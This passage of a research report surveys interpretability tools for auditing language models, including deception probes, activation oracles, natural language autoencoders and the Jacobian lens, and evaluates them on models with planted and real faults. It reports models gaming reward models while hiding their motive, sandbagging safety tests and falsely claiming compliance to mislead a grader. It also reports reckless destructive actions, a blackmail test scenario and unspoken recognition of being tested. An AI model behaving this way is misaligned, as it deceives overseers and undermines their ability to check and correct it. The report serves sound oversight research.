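To train a probe for deception, researchers collect honest and deceptive replies, run the model on them and save its activations. Training then adjusts w and b until p is high for the deceptive replies and low for the honest ones. In a made-up example with only two activations, training might produce w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A reply with activations (1.5, 0.5) then gives 2(1.5) − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so p = 0.82. A reply with activations (0.5, 1) gives 2(0.5) − 1 − 1 = −1, so p = 0.27. With the alarm threshold at 0.5, the probe flags only the first reply.

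Probes add very little computation when run on live traffic, because the model has already computed the activations they read. A model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token. If each layer has 4,096 activations, a probe on one layer adds 4,096 multiplications, or about one for every two million the model performs.

In February 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, evaluated such probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Its researchers trained one probe on Llama 3.3 70B's activations under contrasting instructions to be honest or dishonest, and another on replies to simple role-play scenarios. They then tested the probes on situations unlike the training examples, including one in which the model concealed insider trading and another in which it deliberately did badly on safety tests. The AUROC ranged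 from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set so that the probe flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chats, it caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive replies. The researchers still considered this too weak to be a robust defence.

If deception is rare, most alarms would be false, as in the earlier example of a scan. On a million replies a day, of which 1,000 are deceptive, the probe would raise about 10,000 false alarms and catch 950 to 990 real cases. The miss rate may also be higher than it looks, because a probe trained on deception that researchers staged might respond to the role-play rather than the deception. Staged examples are easy to label, but labelled cases of a model deceiving people unprompted are much harder to collect.

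A probe can also detect information that the model never uses. Barez and colleagues write that between 2016 and 2019 researchers used probes to build a large catalogue of what activations contain, including sentence length and grammatical categories. They caution that the field still has to consider carefully what it can conclude from finding information in activations.

### Activation oracles

A probe detects only what its training examples were labelled for. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take activations as input and answer many different questions about them in English. An oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. The researchers write a question containing placeholder tokens and insert the studied model's activations there. They scale each inserted activation v to the length of the oracle's own activation h at that placeholder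 and add the two, so the oracle continues with h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The training data had about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about a chatbot's instructions, such as what tone it should take;
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive;
- predictions of up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations.

Training took 10 hours on an H100 processor for a model with 8 billion weights, and 90 hours on the newer H200 for one with 70 billion.

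Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that had learned to keep a secret, although the oracles' training examples involved no secret-keeping. Twenty of these models gave users hints about a word, such as "moon", without ever using it. The oracle named the word only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that secretly followed coded instructions, it scored 59 per cent against 52. The oracles matched or beat the best alternative on three of four tests, counting alternatives that use only outputs. For the secret-keeping tests, the researchers wrote two questions and reported the result for the one that worked better.

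Oracles also make things up. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and asked one about a reply on bypassing electronic locks. It gave an irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names. They also found that rewording a question could move scores by 10 per cent in either direction. Training on a single narrow set of questions probably made both problems worse.

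*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone. Even a correct answer then tells the auditor only what a careful reader could have inferred from the conversation.

### Natural language autoencoders

A question can also prompt a guess. If an auditor asks whether the model took a user for a Russian speaker, the question itself suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, avoid this with a reader that receives no question. Their natural language autoencoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that a short English text replaces the list of features. An activation verbaliser, which starts as a copy of the model under study, turns activations h into a text z. A second copy, the reconstructor R, turns the text back into activations. Training makes the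 average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

as small as possible. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a closer reconstruction.

The objective does not require readable text, and in some early experiments the text turned into gibberish while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which has to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. A penalty then discourages the verbaliser from drifting far from the style of these summaries. After the initial training, the reconstructions typically capture 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations, and the full training raises this to 60 to 80 per cent.

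Researchers cannot look up what a set of activations means, so they checked the descriptions indirectly. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was finishing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activations at the line break mentioned "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description around a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. The new line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the descriptions probably don't contain a private code between the two copies.

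The test closest to a real audit used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that such systems favour chocolate. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated auditor with the new tool but without the training data uncovered this motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Without the tool, it succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools.

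The verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, as it would in a real audit, so its weights already held knowledge of the planted documents. It may have used that knowledge as well as the activations. The choice of layer probably made the test easier than a real audit. The researchers trained the verbaliser on a layer where earlier work had located the relevant feature, whereas an auditor of a new model would not know which layer to choose. Verbalisers trained on a later layer named specific quirks but not the motive behind them.

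The descriptions often contain false details about the text the model has read. One included the quote "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that statements were more likely to be true if they recurred across neighbouring tokens. In their tests, the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, but Chen (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that unsupported details increased. This difference affects whether a developer can expect more training to make the tool more trustworthy.

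More training doesn't always make the tool more useful either. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested verbalisers for Qwen3-8B, an open model, on tasks modelled on audits. Every score rose steeply during the first 100 rounds of training. Some then fell, including the score for showing which technique the model used on a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving.

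### Reading or guessing

Because a verbaliser is a language model, its descriptions may be plausible guesses rather than information read from the activations. The reconstruction test does not rule this out. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activations, which it could do without explaining what they represent.

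A false statement can even improve the reconstruction. Suppose the verbaliser names the same king whenever a text concerns Korea's Joseon dynasty, whether or not the text mentions him. The reconstructor can learn to treat the name as a sign of a Joseon text, and training then rewards the verbaliser for the invented detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this when they deleted statements one at a time. Removing true statements harmed the reconstruction most, but removing false statements on a related topic harmed it more than removing unrelated ones. They conclude that reconstruction is only a weak check on any single statement.

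*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a scoring model could tell the true account of an activation from rival accounts. For each of 40 conversations, the model compared the true account with eight rivals, one at a time. The true account won all 320 comparisons when the rivals described other activations, but only 56 to 64 per cent when they were fluent rewrites of it with one, two or four statements falsified. Guessing would win 50 per cent. An auditor who needs to know whether a model planned to disclose an error or hide it faces the harder test, because both accounts describe the same activation.

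The doubt is greatest for statements about what a model believes, because nobody can check these against the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied one such belief, that the model is being tested. The descriptions mentioned testing more often on evaluations than on real traffic, and tended to mention it less when researchers made the evaluations more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the activations tracks this difference. But activations that reflect only that a prompt looks artificial would produce the same pattern.

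Better training may reduce the guessing. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase in which another model rewards true statements and penalises false ones. The descriptions became much more accurate about the text, but they became vague when the researchers applied the same reward throughout training. The method also corrects only statements that someone can verify. Chen changed how the descriptions are scored. A second model estimates the whole range of activations that fit a description, instead of reconstructing a single set, and the verbaliser learns to write descriptions that make the real activations likely under that estimate. This slowed the growth in unsupported details.

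### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

A tool that cannot write sentences has less room to invent things. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which involves no trained reader. They measured how a tiny change to each activation at one layer shifts the activations of the final layer, at the same token and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. This gives one matrix J per layer. The lens then computes

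softmax(W · norm(Jh)),

where h is the activations, W is the model's own table for turning final activations into word scores, norm is a rescaling step, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of single tokens that h tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later.

The researchers checked the lists by changing the activations. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and "Soccer" appeared prominently in the list just before the model named it. When they swapped the directions for soccer and rugby, the model answered "Rugby". In another test, the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The list showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven". On two models with planted misbehaviour, the lens showed words such as "reward" and "bias" for one and "secretly" and "trick" for the other.

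Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the activations that a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25, can express. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations but strongly influences what the model can report. When the researchers swapped the J-space part of one concept for another's, the new answer entered the model's five most likely words in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest of the concept. Anthropic reports that when the model could not use its J-space at all, it still conversed normally but lost more advanced abilities.

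The lens handles only concepts with a single-token name, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related, and some lists make no sense. The most serious limit for an auditor is that routine computation can bypass the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might bypass it too, so a list without suspicious words does not rule out misalignment.

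### Cost, speed and maturity

| Method | What a new model requires | What each reading costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled examples for each property | One multiplication per activation | A score for one property |
| Jacobian lens | An average over 1,000 prompts | One matrix multiplication per layer, plus word scores | A ranked list of words |
| Activation oracle | 10 H100 hours (8 billion weights) | A short generated answer | An answer to a chosen question |
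| Natural language autoencoder | About 576 H100 hours (27 billion weights), plus initial training | About 500 generated tokens | A description without a question |
| Sparse dictionary | Expensive training, then a label for each feature | One pass through the encoder | A list of active features |
| Attribution graph | About 3,844 H100 hours (9 billion weights) | One to two hours of a researcher's time if annotated by hand | A map of the steps to one token |

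The training runs differ in purpose and model size, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, training an oracle for a model with 8 billion weights took less than a three-hundredth of the computing that a transcoder for a model with 9 billion would need. The Jacobian lens takes so little computing that *JLence* rebuilt it on a Mac for open models with up to 9 billion weights. Oracles also worked on altered versions of a model without retraining, and natural language autoencoders seem to as well. Developers can therefore start training either tool on an early version of a model and have it ready before release.

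Natural language autoencoders take too much compute for live monitoring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider them impractical for more than about 10,000 tokens of a single transcript. Describing that many tokens would already require generating about 5 million tokens of text. Averaging the activations over several tokens reduces the compute, but Bazzani and Mossing found that this can hide a signal present at only one token.

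Probes are the closest to reliable detection because their fixed score and threshold let auditors count misses and false alarms, provided they have labelled examples of the problem. Oracles could reach the same level for a fixed question if someone measured their error rates on it. Natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens currently provide useful evidence, as dictionaries and circuits do. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which several activation-based methods, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether prompt edits would change a model's behaviour. None of these methods is near assurance, because each examines only part of what a model computes.

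Progress on these tools counts toward Anthropic's 2027 goal, which requires detecting most problems but not explaining them. A verbaliser might point to a problem nobody had listed, as one did when it led Anthropic to the faulty training data behind Claude's unexpected replies in Russian. Researchers could then build labelled examples and train a probe with a known miss rate. But finding a problem this way doesn't show how the model produces it, and some problems may never appear in the verbaliser's text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger that a model cannot put into words, although mechanistic methods can detect it. For problems like that, probes and verbalisers cannot replace the slower work on dictionaries and circuits.

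## Whether networks are easier to read than researchers assumed

Researchers built dictionaries, transcoders and activation verbalisers largely because they had given up on reading neurons directly. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks squeeze unrelated features into shared neurons, in which case a single neuron has no one meaning. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence and that most neurons in current models have one main function. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 paper that argued that neurons mix unrelated features, and he started OpenAI's 2023 project to explain neurons automatically, so he is arguing against his own earlier work. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. It was worth $1.25 billion in February 2026, according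 to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

### The neuron for cats and cars

The best-known polysemantic neuron, 4e:55 in Google's 2014 image model InceptionV1, fires for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. "Zoom In" (2020) treated these as unrelated concepts, and superposition became the leading explanation for neurons like this.

Cammarata had seen the images that activate this neuron hundreds of times before he asked what single thing it might detect. Within seconds he thought of a V shape, like that of a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. Some predictions based on this description hold for other images. The neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Round shapes inhibit it,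 according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

These are hand-picked cases, so they don't show how often the description fails. Cammarata clarified on 30 October that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is what they have in common. Someone who sees the neuron fire would have to look at other neurons to learn whether the picture contains a cat.

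Cammarata's general explanation is recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects as training goes on. One neuron in a language model began with the letters "iy", went on to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that makes text unreadable to people. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes a passage in which Cammarata decodes the addresses and finds "pr" words in them. If the things a neuron detects are related in this way, an auditor who knows some of them can guess at the rest. That would not work under superposition, which would group them arbitrarily.

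Cammarata's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, an image classifier. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He kept its size and training data the same but made architectural changes that the field has since adopted to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition is right, neurons in a network that is too small should start responding to unrelated things. The smaller versions had coarser neurons instead, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. This evidence is limited because InceptionV1 only classifies images and Cammarata himself judged what counts as easy to interpret.

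Even if every neuron had a single meaning, superposition could still exist elsewhere in the network. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from neurons having several meanings. For example, GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI language model, has 307,200 neurons that all write into the same 1,600 numbers at each token. If the neurons represent anything like 307,200 different features, those numbers must represent far more than 1,600 features, which is superposition. Many probes and dictionaries read these shared numbers, so neurons with single meanings would not make the numbers easier to untangle.

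### What the percentages count

In OpenAI's 2023 project, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron in GPT-2 XL and scored it by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. Researchers later did the same with dictionary features. The neuron explanations captured more than half of the variation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 per cent. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether these neurons were active on all text about the concept named in the explanation, and only on that text, and whether changing the neurons changed how the model handled the concept. Even the explanations that GPT-4 rated with the highest confidence had high error rates.

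Cammarata's newer figures count different things.

| Share | Model | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL | Neurons whose short explanation captured over half the variation in their activations |
| About 70% | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 |
| Roughly 90% | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job, in a preliminary audit |

The neurons of GPT-2 XL did not change between 2023 and 2026, so the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent must come from better tools and a different test. Sampling error is only about four points either way. Mowshowitz raises a similar objection to the more famous comparison, from 1.7 to 90 per cent, which also involves a different model.

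It changes the unit as well. A neuron in a recent language model such as Qwen3-32B multiplies two readings of its input x to get its activation,

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x),

and then adds a × d to the numbers passing through the network, where g, u and d are lists of weights. SiLU acts as a gate. It is close to zero when g · x is strongly negative and close to g · x when it is strongly positive. Suppose the gate gives 2. If u · x is 3, the activation is 6 and the neuron adds 6d. If u · x is −3, the activation is −6 and the neuron adds the opposite, −6d. The positive and negative sides are the neuron's two poles, and they can do different jobs.

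A neuron that does one job when its activation is positive and a different job when it is negative counts as two clean poles. If 90 per cent of poles were clean and the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 81 per cent of neurons would have two clean poles. GPT-2 XL's neurons have almost no negative activations, so this problem doesn't affect the 70 per cent figure.

Of the other 10 per cent of poles in the Qwen3-32B audit, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. These shares depend on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and the steam engines of the period. An auditor could count the weaker responses as offshoots of one job or as extra jobs. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates from small samples that closer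 to 97 per cent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He warns against relying too heavily on any single score, and says he included one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

### Objections and the first tests

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look like mixtures. Loose definitions are a danger here because a broad enough phrase can cover almost any set of passages.

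Nanda's other objection would apply even if every label were right. People may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks, and an auditor who read the two labels separately would see nothing wrong.

Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. His figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be true, because knowing what a neuron responds to is a small part of knowing what the network computes with it.

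Goodfire published the technical paper that Cammarata had promised on 10 November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. To answer the charge of looseness, they defined a neuron's jobs by its circuits, meaning what drives the neuron and what later parts of the network do with its output. Most neurons had one job, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though they concede that some neurons do mix several jobs.

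Tigges and colleagues also tested whether written descriptions of neurons are good enough to predict how the neurons behave. Given only a description, a language model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off and substituted activations that the model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired, though only where the neuron was strongly active. Agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, so the descriptions captured something about what causes a neuron to fire.

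The paper's third claim is that few neurons matter at a time. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the chosen groups raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, published on 28 November, the pseudonymous researcher or group inneratom-ai (2026) tested this claim on 23 open models, counting how many neurons each had to keep to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed at each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary models tested, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

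Goodfire's result also depends on leaving out one group of neurons, which processes every token in the model it tested. When inneratom-ai included that group, the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule was about 18 per cent instead of 7.8. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90 per cent claim but plans to. It reported the count in its first LessWrong post, so it has little track record, but anyone can repeat the measurements on the same open models.

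Research outside Goodfire gives the essay partial support. Before the essay appeared, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had found that neurons describe a model's activity about as sparsely as dictionary features do. In the same month, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still described neurons with several unrelated meanings as widespread. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, may explain part of the disagreement because it looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in an 8-billion-weight Llama model fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the output towards the word "John".

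Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. This is weaker than Cammarata's claim, because a neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions.

### Training a model to be legible

If ordinary networks prove harder to read than Cammarata hopes, developers could instead train networks to be easier to read. The most developed attempt is OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which Gao and colleagues published in November 2025. In an ordinary transformer, a neuron can read from and write to every number passing through the network. Gao and colleagues forced most of the weights to zero during training, leaving about one non-zero weight in a thousand in the sparsest models, so each neuron has only a few connections for researchers to trace.

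The researchers tested the models on simple programming tasks. In one, the model had to close a piece of quoted text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They removed parts of the network to find the smallest circuit that could still do the task. In that circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the result to the end of the text. Across their tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predict text equally well.

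At a given size, a model with fewer non-zero weights is easier to read but predicts text less well. Larger models offer a better trade-off between readability and capability, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of equal capability, partly because AI processors are designed for networks whose weights are mostly non-zero. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while even GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion weights.

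### What either route would do to the timetable

Cammarata's route would save the most time if it worked on the largest models. Developers would not have to train a dictionary for each model, and AI agents could begin describing its neurons as soon as training ends, before release. Cammarata expects the work to get easier as it proceeds, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing. He suggests mapping the whole network first, since an idea such as "deception" probably breaks down into smaller parts that nobody would know to look for.

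Even with labelled neurons, researchers would have a great deal to read. At the rate inneratom-ai measured for the largest Gemma 3 model, a 500-token reply would involve about 143 million neuron activations. Labels would also not explain why attention heads move information from one token to another, which circuit tracing does not explain either. Neurons are also not the best detectors of problems that auditors can already name. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

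Auditors would therefore mainly gain useful evidence sooner and for more models. Reliable detection would still require blind tests against known faults, which take time however readable the neurons are. Assurance would also require ruling out harmful combinations of harmless-looking neurons, as Nanda's example shows. Dean Ball of OpenAI called the day the essay was published possibly one of the most important in the history of deep learning. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he allows that Cammarata may be right about the breakthrough and wrong about what it means.

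Weight-sparse models could eventually support stronger claims, because an auditor could follow every connection in a circuit. But a developer that used them for its main products would fall behind. If the computing used to train the best models grows fivefold a year, a legible model that needs 100 times as much computing as an ordinary one would be almost three years behind its rivals, and one that needs 1,000 times as much would be more than four years behind. A slowdown of a year or two would not close that gap, even if the method already worked at frontier scale. Gao and colleagues report early results from a use that needs less computing, in which a sparse model learns to imitate the computations of an ordinary one so that researchers can study the copy. As with a transcoder, researchers would then have to ask whether the copy computes its answers in the same way as the original.

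## What interpretability found that behavioural tests missed

Auditors have used interpretability tools to discover problems nobody suspected, to confirm suspicions, and to explain problems already known. An explanation can help developers fix a problem, but only after something else has revealed it. Even a discovery is weak evidence for interpretability if an easier behavioural method would have found the same problem. The evidence so far comes from models in which researchers planted a problem and from a handful of commercial models, nearly all of them Anthropic's.

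### Anthropic's auditing game

In March 2025 Anthropic ran a blind auditing game on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score an AI's answers during training. Researchers later used the same version to test natural language autoencoders. The model had learned about the flaws from documents on an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate and lower scores for advice to see a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and to hide its reason. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

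Access to the training data mattered more than the ability to look inside the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier successes on this model relied crucially on the training data. Automated auditors later succeeded with a sparse dictionary trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the dictionary's training data left out the invented study. The dictionary may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

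When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit in 2026, their autoencoder let auditors uncover the motive without the training data, though only in a small share of attempts. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and read descriptions of the reply's activations that identified this as a known bias of reward models. Sparse dictionaries did not reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that reward models are biased. The autoencoder did not help auditors find many more of the planted preferences, but it helped them connect odd behaviour they had already seen to a motive.

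Auditors who could search the documents from the model's initial training had a much easier method. They searched for something like "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the autoencoder was little more than a distraction. The autoencoder did help auditors who could search all the training data, because they expected the fault to come from the later stages of training and mostly looked there. The advantage is therefore clearest for an auditor who can read activations but not training data. Few auditors are in that position, since a developer can normally read both and outside evaluators rarely see either.

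### AuditBench's comparison of tools

AuditBench covers a wider range of planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, as the auditor 16 times on each target model with each set of tools. With chat alone, it identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without using the target's internals. It had the target continue many different texts, begun by a helper model, outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools, which had the target write the user's next message or continue a reply the helper had started, reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent respectively.

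Interpretability tools helped most on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. On these, the auditor's success rate averaged 46.9 per cent with the five interpretability tools, compared with 40.2 per cent with chat alone. On targets trained on example conversations, the tools made almost no difference. On targets with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered the auditor's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The worst-performing tool altered the target's activations to make it more honest, which cut the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent. The altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted effort on these false confessions.

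One planted behaviour was a quiet bias against AI regulation. On one version of this model, the auditor found the bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse dictionary, whose active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, and in 15 with each of two tools that used only outputs. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the interpretability tools helped the auditor find this. When the model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the auditor found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 on another.

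Sheshadri and colleagues also found that useful evidence did not always lead the auditor to the right answer. For the model that cheated on impossible programming tasks, the auditor saw dictionary features for the format of competitive programming problems, but it asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. It also misread behavioural evidence. When another model became increasingly peppy during a conversation, the auditor read summaries that described the escalation but mistook it for flattery. A more capable auditor might use both kinds of evidence better, so these results may understate what the tools can do.

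The benchmark may also overstate how well behavioural tools work. The best behavioural tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, probably because continuing a document brings out what the training documents contained. On the hardest group of models, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which tested audits of models with planted clinical biases, found that auditors using only outputs did much better on models that mentioned their bias more often (a rank correlation of 0.79). A model that never mentions its fault would be harder for them to audit. In the UK AI Security Institute's game, auditors who saw only the models' outputs could not identify which models deliberately underperformed.

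### Faults in Claude before its release

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also describe several cases from Anthropic's audits of its own commercial models, in which nobody had planted the faults.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The replies revealed the fault but not its cause. In five such conversations, the autoencoder's descriptions showed that the model had settled on the user's supposed native language long before it used that language. In one, the descriptions referred to Russian before the apparent trigger, the word "vodka", appeared, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". This led them to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. A search of the training data for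 mismatched languages might have found the same examples.

In another case, an automated behavioural audit found that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools. The researchers gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

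The best example comes from Claude Mythos Preview. During one training task, the model was told not to use macros, which are shorthand commands. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. Descriptions of its activations included reasoning about how to mislead a grader, none of which appeared in what the model wrote. A reviewer who compared the code with the false line would have caught the lie but could only have guessed at the reason.

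In a simpler test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited a description of its activations to say that even numbers were penalised, and altered the activations to match. The model gave odd numbers much more often, which suggests that the description captured something that influenced its choice.

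Behavioural tests found that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a task, according to Anthropic's system card, the report that accompanied the model. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressive while taking them, which made it harder to dismiss them as innocent mistakes.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Models sometimes say that they suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model said this too often for the results to be reliable. The evaluator could make that decision from the model's outputs alone, but interpretability matters more when a model recognises a test without saying so.

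Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken recognition of being tested in Opus 4.6 on seven alignment tests and nine capability tests. For each reply, they had the autoencoder describe the activations at 50 randomly chosen tokens, and counted the reply as showing recognition if any description referred to a test. More than 5 per cent of replies showed recognition on 10 of the 16 tests. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output.

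The 5 per cent threshold is low for a method that flags a reply based on one description in 50. If the autoencoder wrongly mentioned a test at one token in a thousand, about 5 per cent of replies would be flagged by accident. For comparison, the researchers flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both conversations about designing tests. The result is much clearer on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, where *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports a share of 26 per cent, compared with under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

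The method can also miss suspicion that the model states in its reply. In one test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, and the testers watch whether it resorts to blackmail. The model mentioned a test more often than the autoencoder detected that suspicion, partly because the method sampled only 50 tokens from a reply thousands of tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure only to compare tests, and do not treat a reading of 20 per cent as a 20 per cent chance that the model suspects a test.

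A tester could instead ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might work, but point out that the question may lead the model to a conclusion it had not reached earlier, and that a deceptive model might lie. Another behavioural method is to rewrite test questions to look like ordinary requests and see whether the model behaves differently.

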